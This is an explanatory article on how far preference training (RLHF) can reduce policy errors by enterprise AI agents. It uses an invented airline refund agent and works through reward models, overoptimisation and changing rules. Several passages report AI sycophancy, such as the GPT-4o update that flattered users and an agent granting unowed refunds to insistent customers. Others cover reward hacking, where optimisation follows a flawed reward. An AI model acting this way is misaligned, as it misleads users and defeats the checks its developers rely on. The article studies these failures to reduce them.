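# Limits of RLHF for reducing runtime errors in specialised enterprise domains under changing policies

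## How preference training works and what counts as a runtime error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference training, fine-tunes a language model toward outputs that people prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted the method to turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions.

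Companies now use such models as agents, meaning that the language model acts through tools, for example to issue a refund or edit a customer's record. An agent has to follow the company policy, the organisation's written rules on matters such as refund limits, identity checks and reporting duties. Those rules change, often after the developer has finished training the model. A runtime error is a wrong action, omission or statement by a deployed agent, judged against the rules in force at that moment. Residual error is the runtime error that remains after all of a deployed model's training. There is dispute over how much of it preference training can remove in specialised business settings with changing rules.

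### An airline refund agent

An enterprise agent has five parts: the model, its tools, the company policy, the company's records and the customer. The model reads the customer's message and the policy text, calls a tool to look something up or change a record, reads the result, and continues until it can give a final reply. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, builds its practice environments the same way. Each has a database and about 35 tools that read and write it, so tool calls can change the records. Companies differ in how much they let the agent do. The customer-support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) can retrieve information through a fixed set of tools but cannot take any servicing action itself.

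An invented airline, Larkfield Air, gives its agent both powers. The agent can look up a booking, cancel it, pay a refund, issue a travel credit or pass the case to an employee. Under the company policy, a customer who cancels at least 24 hours before departure receives a full refund, and a customer who cancels later receives a travel credit. A customer who is too ill to fly and shows a doctor's certificate receives a full refund at any time before departure. Any refund above €1,000 needs an employee's approval.

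On 1 June, after the model's training has ended, Larkfield tightens the first rule from 24 hours to 72. A customer who cancels 48 hours before departure was due a refund in May but is due a credit in June. This is a changed-rule case, meaning that the update changed its correct handling. The correct handling of a cancellation made a week ahead stays the same.

### Preference training step by step

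*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) established the procedure that became standard. The OpenAI team worked with about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text.

The procedure begins with demonstrations. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For Larkfield, a demonstration would be a complete and correct handling of one cancellation, including tool calls. It has to rely on information that the agent can obtain. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, human support staff wrote replies using customer facts and procedural knowledge that the agent could not access. A model fine-tuned on adapted versions of those replies did significantly worse than its stronger teacher model, and the researchers switched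 to demonstrations generated by a teacher model.

Ouyang and colleagues next collected comparisons by showing each contractor four to nine answers to the same prompt and asking for a ranking. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with each other on which answer was better about 73 percent of the time.

From these pairs the team fitted a reward model, a model that predicts which of two answers a rater would prefer. Let $x$ be the prompt, which for an agent includes the conversation so far, the policy text and any tool results, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be two possible answers. The reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

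$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters, written $\phi$, to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

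$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose, $y_l$ is the answer the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded pairs.

Only the difference between two scores enters either formula. Zhao's monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to the same prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The scores therefore have no fixed zero. A high score means that an answer is preferred to other answers to the same prompt, and no threshold marks compliance with the refund policy. A simple choice between two answers also doesn't record how strongly the rater felt, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A rater who marks a wrong refund of €40 as the worse answer supplies the same label as one who marks a wrong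 refund of €4,000.

In the last step the language model learns to produce high-scoring answers. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability under the reference model, usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. Training seeks the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

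The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and the answers the model produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

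This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the old model, re-weighted toward higher-scoring answers. Suppose that a Larkfield customer cancels ten hours before departure under the original rule, and that only two replies are possible. The reference model wrongly promises a refund nine times in ten and correctly offers a credit one time in ten, and the reward model scores the credit two points higher. With $\beta = 1$ the share of correct replies rises from 10 to 45 percent. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 86 percent. A lower price or a wider gap in scores would push it further, but no finite gap brings the wrong reply to exactly zero.

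Developers approach this optimum by trial because nobody can list all possible answers to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that samples answers, has the reward model score them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each trial consisted of one prompt and one answer, whereas a refund agent may take a dozen actions before a case closes. Their main measure of success was how often raters preferred the trained model's answers to those of a baseline. By that measure the method worked very well, since raters preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, it did not measure the share of cases handled according to a rule. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers in production usually keep updating the preference data, the safety rules and the reward model rather than running the procedure only once.

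Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model, because the exact solution above gives the difference in reward between two answers in terms of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to them. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a reinforcement-learning loop. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model.

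### Preference rewards and outcome rewards

A preference reward comes from a learned judge of which answer is better, while an outcome reward comes from a program, such as a unit test, that checks the result. Verma (2026) makes the same distinction in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describing preference tuning as teaching taste and training with checkable rewards as teaching judgment.

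In the earlier example, a customer cancels ten hours before departure. For a preference reward, a rater or a reward model compares two transcripts and picks the better one, weighing tone, clarity and correctness together. For an outcome reward, a program checks the database after the conversation for a cancelled booking, a credit of the right amount and no refund. The agent scores 1 if all three conditions are met and 0 otherwise. Chang and colleagues use this kind of reward in the general tool-use stage of their model's training, with no partial credit for intermediate steps. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to Atlassian's business software, using a program that checks the agent's tool calls, including their order and the values the agent filled in.

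A database check does not cover what the agent told the customer unless someone writes a further check for that. It also has the policy built into it. Suppose a program written in May gives full marks for refunding a customer who cancels 48 hours ahead. If the policy changes in June, the program will keep rewarding that refund until an engineer edits it. Preference labels collected in May also become outdated, and correcting them requires collecting new judgments.

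Most current models are trained with both kinds of reward, along with other signals. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes training after the initial text-prediction phase as a combination of demonstrations, preference signals, checkable rewards and feedback from interaction. Chang and colleagues document one such sequence in full. It has eight stages: demonstrations, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding and on following instructions, then three stages of practice as an agent, and finally RLHF. They put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and they use it to make final replies concise, helpful and harmless. They collected no new human judgments for this stage and relied on a publicly available reward model. If an airline builds on such a model, the preferences it was trained on come from raters who never saw the airline's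 refund rules.

Commercial developers disclose less. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining, and that paid workers contribute through preference selection among other tasks. Its account of the training process does not break the work down by method.

An error rate measured on a deployed agent therefore reflects every stage of training, along with the wording of the instructions and the design of the tools. Isolating the contribution of RLHF would require running the same model on the same business tasks just before and just after that stage. Chang and colleagues report such a comparison for open-ended requests, instruction following and mathematics, but not for customer service. Their model's score on simulated retail service rose by 9.8 points during an earlier stage, which used outcome rewards.

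### Four kinds of runtime error

Runtime errors differ in where the fault lies, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another. All four kinds can occur in the Larkfield agent.

**The rule is missing or out of date.** On 2 June a customer cancels a €400 ticket 48 hours before departure. The agent's instructions still contain the old policy, or its search returns last year's page, or it has no policy text and relies on what the model learned in training. The agent refunds €400, which is correct given the information it has.

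**The rule is present but misapplied.** The agent has the June text. A customer writes at 3 p.m. on Tuesday to cancel a flight that leaves at 9 a.m. on Friday, 66 hours later. The agent counts Tuesday to Friday as three days, wrongly concludes that the 72-hour condition is met, and pays the refund.

**The agent never finds out a deciding fact.** A customer cancels 20 hours before departure and gives no reason. The agent reads the right rule, does the arithmetic correctly and issues a credit. She is in hospital and has a doctor's certificate, which entitles her to a full refund, but the agent never asked why she was cancelling. In other cases the missing fact is in the company's own records and the agent fails to look it up.

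**The written rule is wrong.** Whoever drafted the June update applied the 72-hour limit to "all cancellations" and forgot about flights that Larkfield itself cancels. The airline owes those passengers a refund, but an agent that follows the text will always give them a credit. This difference between the written policy and what the organisation requires is called a specification gap. The agent's response counts as a runtime error because "the rules in force" means what the organisation actually requires, and the written policy is only the usual record of that.

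These kinds of error are easy to confuse from the outside. A wrong refund of €400 in early June looks the same in the accounts whether the agent had the old policy text or miscounted the hours under the new one. Telling the two apart requires a log of the policy text the model had when it acted. In some cases, the agent both works from an outdated rule and miscounts the hours.

Researchers and engineers disagree about how to reduce these errors. Some think preference training has built-in limits because it rewards what raters like rather than compliance with a rule. Others think most of these errors come from insufficient or misdirected training, and that better data and outcome rewards can remove them. A third group thinks company rules belong outside the model's weights, in text supplied when the model is used and in external checks, which are ordinary software that tests a proposed action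 against a business rule before the action takes effect.

The three views differ on four questions. How often does an agent still make errors when it has the right rule? What happens to its behaviour when the rules change after training? Do improvements in average performance extend to rare, costly cases? And what can any of these remedies achieve when the written policy is incomplete or mistaken?

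## The view that preference training has built-in limits

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) gave this view its best-known form in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They surveyed the problems of RLHF and sorted them into tractable and fundamental ones. A problem is tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, for instance by choosing raters more carefully, and fundamental if any method that overcame it would no longer be a form of RLHF. They call the line between the groups soft, and count careless mistakes by raters as tractable even though nobody can eliminate them entirely.

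Several of the fundamental problems they identify apply to a refund agent. People judge difficult work badly, and a confident answer can mislead them. A reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels. A language model can fail in use even if every reward it received in training was correct. Applied to company rules, the argument is that RLHF trains a model to increase estimated human approval, whereas the company needs actions that comply with its policy. More RLHF therefore reduces runtime errors only to the extent that approval matches compliance. The two diverge when raters do not know the rule, when training leads the model to answers unlike any that raters compared, when a case is too rare to reach a rater, or when the rule changes after the rating.

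### Raters who do not know the rule

Suppose a rater compares two Larkfield transcripts from June in which the customer cancels 48 hours before departure. In one the agent warmly confirms a refund, and in the other it explains that only a credit is due. A rater who doesn't know the 72-hour rule or the departure time can judge only tone and clarity, and so will often prefer the transcript with the refund.

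Casper and colleagues describe a similar failure in robotics. Raters watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters and the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. Casper and colleagues consider missing information a tractable problem, since developers can show raters more, but they consider the difficulty of the work itself a fundamental one. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

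Even a rater who knows the rule records only one choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that this choice merges correctness, politeness, safety and clarity, so a reward model may learn to favour long or polite answers instead of good ones. They trained ten models on a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Scores rose to as much as 0.84 when they added measurements of the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. These additions made the models better at predicting what raters choose, but none of them measures compliance with a rule.

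Hiring raters who know the domain works, but expert time is expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices and gave 1,539 scores against written criteria. This took about 242 hours, or just under five minutes per judgment. At that pace, 30,000 comparisons would take roughly 2,400 hours.

Experts can apply their knowledge to more answers if they write down their criteria. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators with legal training first wrote a rubric, a list of what a sound answer must contain. A program or an AI model then scored candidate answers, and answers with a clear gap in score were paired. An annotator checked each pair against the rubric. *LegalRewardBench* includes only the pairs on which the annotator and the automatic score agreed.

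Some developers replace human judges with AI models. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one AI model judged 2,400 answers to legal questions, and three others then judged them again. Only 1.2 percent of the resulting preference pairs changed direction, so the labels depend little on the choice of AI judge, though all four judges could still share a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that human raters who work under the same conditions may also err in the same direction, and that the usual agreement check will not reveal it. For example, if all the Larkfield raters still use the May policy sheet in June, they will agree with each other on wrong answers.

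Using expert raters with a good rubric is therefore a sound way to deal with raters not knowing the rule, as long as someone keeps the rubric current. But once experts have written down what makes a refund correct, a program can check many of the criteria directly, and the developer can use outcome rewards instead.

### How approval turns into agreement

Raters' preferences can also bias a model consistently in one direction, such as towards sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user says or believes even when it is wrong. In a business setting, a sycophantic agent might grant a customer a payout they are not owed because they politely insist.

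Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the path from raters to behaviour. Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the statement and 0 if it does not. In the notation used earlier for the exact solution of the training problem, their first theorem reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

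The left-hand side is the change in the share of agreeing answers. The right-hand side is positive when agreeing answers are over-represented among the reference model's high-scoring answers. When training pressure is weak, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of agreeing and correcting answers, so a modest preference for agreement is enough to create it.

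Strong optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a frequent behaviour in the model. Suppose a Larkfield customer cancels 48 hours ahead in June and writes that the 24-hour rule entitles her to a refund. The agent can agree or correct her, and the reference model agrees one time in ten. If 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, its reward is higher than the correction's by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The share of agreeing replies then rises from 10 to 14 percent with $\beta = 1$, and to 87 percent with the stronger optimisation of $\beta = 0.1$.

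To find out how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others. Preference rewards therefore favoured correction in most cases, but a model was still more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

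On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback on Monday.

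The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". Standard tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

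The update combined several changes, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the user ratings. It does show that user approval can mislead both as a training signal and as a test of the result. A company that judges its refund agent by customer satisfaction runs the same risk, because few customers complain about a refund they were not owed. But by OpenAI's account, the primary reward signal had restrained sycophancy, which is evidence against the idea that every reward signal encourages it.

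*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) presents the strongest form of this view. It argues that a rater's choice between two answers cannot convey everything the rater values, and that agreement with the user is one of the simple features it still conveys. On this account, "no amount of preference data" can remove sycophancy, because the problem is in the structure of the signal.

Casper and colleagues were more cautious in 2023 and wrote that it was unclear how much RLHF causes sycophancy. Later measurements support their caution. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from pure text prediction to the released product. They either put a wrong claim next to a multiple-choice question or waited for the model's answer and then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

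Every model trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, especially when they came from a professor rather than an unreliable stranger, but mostly kept its answers when the user objected. Every later version gave way to objections more often. This change appeared after training on demonstrations, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, while it grew further in the OLMo 2 family. The main experiments used small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that answered with a single letter, and an agent that reasons at length may behave differently.

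These results count against the claim that preference training inherently makes sycophancy worse. It may still be unable to remove sycophancy, since the Tülu 3 models gave in to users more often than the model they were trained from. The results also suggest that false claims in a customer's first message and objections to a correct refusal should be tested separately.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false claim, while leaving the rest of the reward intact. The smallest sufficient penalty just cancels the advantage of agreement, which is 0.41 points in the Larkfield example. They prove that this is the least disruptive correction that prevents an increase in sycophancy, and they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced it. However, the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, because training against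 an unreliable one teaches the model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer must also know that the claim is false. For a refund agent, this means checking the claim against the current rule and the booking, which requires knowledge that approval-based ratings may lack.

### Answers the reward model never saw

Even with well-informed and impartial raters, a reward model has to score answers that no rater compared. Training the language model makes this harder, because it shifts the model's answers toward those that score well and away from those the raters compared. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) derived an upper bound on the harm this shift can cause.

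Let $r^*$ be the reward that the developer really wants and $\hat r$ the learned one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers behind the reward model's training, and $D_\pi$ the distribution of prompts in use together with the trained model's answers to them. Then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\,\big| \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}\,, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}$$

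The left-hand side is the reward-shift error, which is the error in the average reward once the model is in use. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of cases it learned from. The coverage coefficient, $C(\pi)$, measures how badly those cases represent the ones in use, and equals 1 when the two distributions match. The divergence $\chi^2$ averages the squared ratio between them, so cases that are common in use but scarce in the labels dominate it. The full bound also includes a term for the sampling error from testing on a limited number of prompts and answers, and another for the error from capping extreme values when estimating the KL penalty, which is common practice.

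The coverage coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for prompts and one for the model. Suppose that cancellations between 24 and 72 hours before departure make up 1 in 1,000 labelled prompts but 1 in 10 prompts in use. If everything else keeps its proportions, the prompt factor is 3.3. In the earlier example, training raised the share of correct replies from 10 to 86 percent, which gives a model factor of 2.7. This shift raises the factor even though it is entirely an improvement, because any move away from the reference model counts. The product is about 8.9, so if a reward model has a typical error of 0.05 on the kind of data it was trained on, its estimate of the average reward in use could be off by up to 0.45.

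The bound is an upper limit, and the actual error may be far smaller. It also assumes that every kind of case in use has some chance of appearing in the labels. Where that assumption fails, the coefficient is infinite and the theory offers no guarantee. Tang and colleagues also assume a single fixed $r^*$, so the theorem does not cover a change of policy.

Experiments confirm that good results on familiar data can hide poor transfer. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of preferences and tested them on others of the same broad type, such as different collections about harmlessness. A smaller reward model, the teacher, supplied the labels to test whether a larger student could outperform it. One student clearly beat its teacher on the collection it had learned from but fell 0.39 percentage points behind it on another.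 The experiments do not measure how human labels transfer, but the shift they tested is mild compared with moving from general harmlessness ratings to an airline's refund rules.

When a reward model is wrong in a way that training can exploit, its score stops tracking true quality. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case from legal reasoning. The researchers deliberately rewarded surface features of the answers and tracked true reward separately. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the surface reward rose from -0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Actual reward models usually track quality better than this, so the experiment shows how far optimisation can follow a bad signal, not how bad the signals in commercial use are.

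More labels help less than one might hope. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues had found that true quality first rises as a model moves away from its reference and later stalls or falls, a pattern that researchers call overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons to the picture. If $M$ is that number and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

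$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Whichever quantity is smaller limits the gain. Letting the model move further does not help without more labels, and the gain depends on the number of labels only through its logarithm. When labels are the limit, going from 30,000 labelled comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 11 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of the human rater and training smaller reward models on its choices. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

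This is strong evidence against buying more of the same data, but weaker evidence against buying different data. The theory assumes that whoever chooses the comparisons doesn't know which prompts will come up later, whereas a company that has just changed its refund deadline knows exactly which cases it needs. The formula also concerns average reward on general chat requests, not the number of broken rules.

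Developers usually respond to overoptimisation by collecting comparisons of the model's current answers at intervals during training and using them to update the reward model. Casper and colleagues describe this as the standard remedy, and the bound supports it, because labelled answers that resemble the model's current ones lower the coverage coefficient. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that although such retraining slows overoptimisation, each round helps less than the last. Each round also requires new ratings.

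The other option is a more robust reward model. Le and colleagues propose ANCHOR, which penalises the reward model when its internal representations drift far from those it had before fine-tuning. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with other methods, but one of the resulting models did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar collection. The method needs no additional labels, only a second copy of the model during training. However, a company still cannot be sure it will work on its own cases without testing it on them.

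### Cases too rare to reach a rater

Some cases never enter the preference data. Suppose that one Larkfield cancellation in 50,000 comes from the executor of a passenger who has died, and that the policy grants a full refund in that situation. If the developer draws 30,000 comparisons at random from the airline's traffic, the probability that none of them concerns an executor is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\Big)^{30{,}000} \approx e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

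A preference dataset needs about 150,000 comparisons to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one about executors. A single comparison is weak evidence, given how often the contractors who compared responses for Ouyang and colleagues disagreed. An average of 20 comparisons about executors would require a dataset of a million. An airline with a million cancellations a year will handle about 20 involving executors. Such cases are just as rare in any test set drawn at random.

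A capable model may still read the clause about executors and apply it correctly when the preference data contains no such case. The calculation shows only that preference labels will often have contributed nothing specific to the case, so the result depends on how well the model generalises and on the policy text it is given.

Training on comparisons can also lead a model to undervalue rare benefits that do appear in the data. Casper and colleagues give an example with two actions. Raters always value the first at 1. They value the second at 10 on the 40 percent of examples where they recognise its value, and at 0 on the rest. The first action wins 60 percent of the comparisons, although the second has an average value of 4. The same problem arises with a Larkfield agent that asks every late canceller for the reason. The question wastes a moment for most customers but secures a full refund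 for the few who have a doctor's certificate. Raters who see mostly ordinary cases will prefer an agent that doesn't ask.

Deliberate sampling works for rare cases that a company can name. Casper and colleagues recommend collecting more examples that are difficult for the reward model, as well as diverse and adversarial ones. At the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, judging twenty invented executor cases would take less than two hours. Knowing which cases to write is harder, because a policy with ten yes-or-no conditions allows 1,024 combinations, and the staff who write test cases tend to think of the ones they have already seen. Targeted labels therefore reduce errors much more on known exceptions than on combinations that nobody anticipated.

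### Labels that go out of date

A correct label can become wrong overnight. Suppose that in May raters judge replies to a Larkfield customer who cancels 48 hours before departure, and that they rightly prefer "grant the refund" to "offer a credit" with probability 0.9. A reward model that fits their choices gives the refund a lead of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. By the exact solution of the training problem, the odds of granting the refund become

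$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refund})}{\pi^*(\text{credit})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refund})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{credit})} \times 9^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model chooses each reply half of the time, the optimal model favours the refund by 9 to 1 at a KL weight of $\beta = 1$ and by 81 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$. Both models improve on the reference model in May, when the refund is correct. On 1 June the correct answer changes, and they are wrong in 90 and 99 percent of these cases respectively, so the more strongly optimised model does more harm even though it did better in May.

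A better reference model only weakens the effect. If the reference model already offers a credit nine times in ten, which is right under the new rule, training on the May labels still brings it to an even split at $\beta = 1$ and to 9 to 1 in favour of the wrong refund at $\beta = 0.5$.

New labels solve this if the developer also removes the old ones. Suppose Larkfield has 30,000 May comparisons about one kind of cancellation and adds 3,000 from June, in which raters prefer the credit with probability 0.9. Across the combined data, raters still prefer the refund 83 percent of the time, so the reward model will continue to favour it. The developer has to find every label that depended on the old deadline, discard or reverse it, and retrain both the reward model and the language model. Until then, the agent acts on the May preferences. Casper and colleagues mention that people's preferences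 change over time as one reason why a fixed reward function represents them badly. A company knows the date on which its rule changes, but it needs records that connect labels to rules to find the affected labels.

The calculation assumes that the reward model scores May and June cases the same way. That is true if the prompt leaves out the policy text, or if the text has no effect on the model's scores. A developer can avoid the problem by conditioning the reward on the rule, which means including the policy text in the prompt and having raters judge the same cancellation under several versions of it. The refund is the better answer under a 24-hour limit, and the credit is better under a 72-hour limit. Each label remains correct after the policy changes because it applies only to the version shown with it.

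The method works only if the reward model changes its ranking when the text changes. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this for style in *RMGAP*. For each task, they produced four answers that differed in features such as formality and length, and wrote four requests, each of which made a different answer the best choice. For example, one request called for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models preferred the right answer in 70 percent of pairs (guessing would give 50) and ranked it first among all four in 49 percent of cases (guessing would give 25).

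A refund deadline is less ambiguous than a matter of style, but changing it from 24 to 72 alters only one number in what may be a long document. Zhou and Li's results therefore do not measure how well a reward model would follow Larkfield's rules, but they are a reason not to assume that an off-the-shelf reward model will adjust when the policy text changes. Training a model to follow the current rule requires data in which the rules vary, along with raters or programs that can apply each version correctly. The company must also supply the current text every time the agent acts.

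## The view that better training can remove most errors

A model learns whatever its training rewards. If the reward is a poor measure of correct work, errors will remain however long the training lasts, and a better reward should remove many of them. People who hold this view accept much of the case against using approval as the reward. They keep reinforcement learning, but have the agent practise on realistic cases and reward it for results that a program, a person or another model has checked. On this account, the Larkfield agent pays wrong refunds because nobody has trained it on enough cancellations with reliably checked results.

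### What preference training achieved

Even the original form of RLHF removed many errors. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, trained by Ouyang and colleagues, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Other measurements are closer to runtime errors. On tasks that call for an answer based only on supplied text, such as summarisation, InstructGPT added invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also followed instructions about code and in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. It still sometimes failed to follow instructions and accepted false premises. The gains came from training on demonstrations and preferences together.

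Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models trained only on demonstrations with models that also had preference training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles, and they tested general instruction-following models on less familiar kinds of instruction. GPT-4 judged the outputs in place of a human. The models with preference training did better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and generalised better particularly when the inputs differed more from the training data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, have since proved, for a simplified reward model, that the generalisation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples if the data cover the relevant features.

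Kirk and colleagues also found that the preference-trained model's answers were much more alike when they sampled 16 for the same prompt. A company may welcome this consistency in a refund agent, but it can hinder further training, because the most common method for training on outcomes learns from differences between answers to the same prompt.

### How a model learns from checked outcomes

That method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), where "policy" means the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO has no second network and instead compares several attempts at the same task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory but usually requires many more attempts per prompt.

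Suppose that a simulated Larkfield customer cancels 48 hours before departure under the June rule. The agent handles the case eight times, each time from the same starting point. A program checks the database after each attempt and awards 1 for the correct result and 0 otherwise. Two attempts succeed. GRPO then gives each attempt $i$ an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here $\bar r = 0.25$ and $s = 0.43$, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has an advantage of -0.58.

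Training next makes the steps of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Let $y_i$ be the text that the model produced in attempt $i$, $|y_i|$ its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $G$ the number of attempts. The model's parameters change so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

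The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides the probability of token $t$ under the updated model by its probability under the model that made the attempts. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow band. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once the probability of a token in a successful attempt has risen by 20 percent, raising it further adds nothing to the objective. This prevents one lucky group of attempts from changing the model too much. Some versions, including the one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), add the KL penalty used in RLHF, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out.

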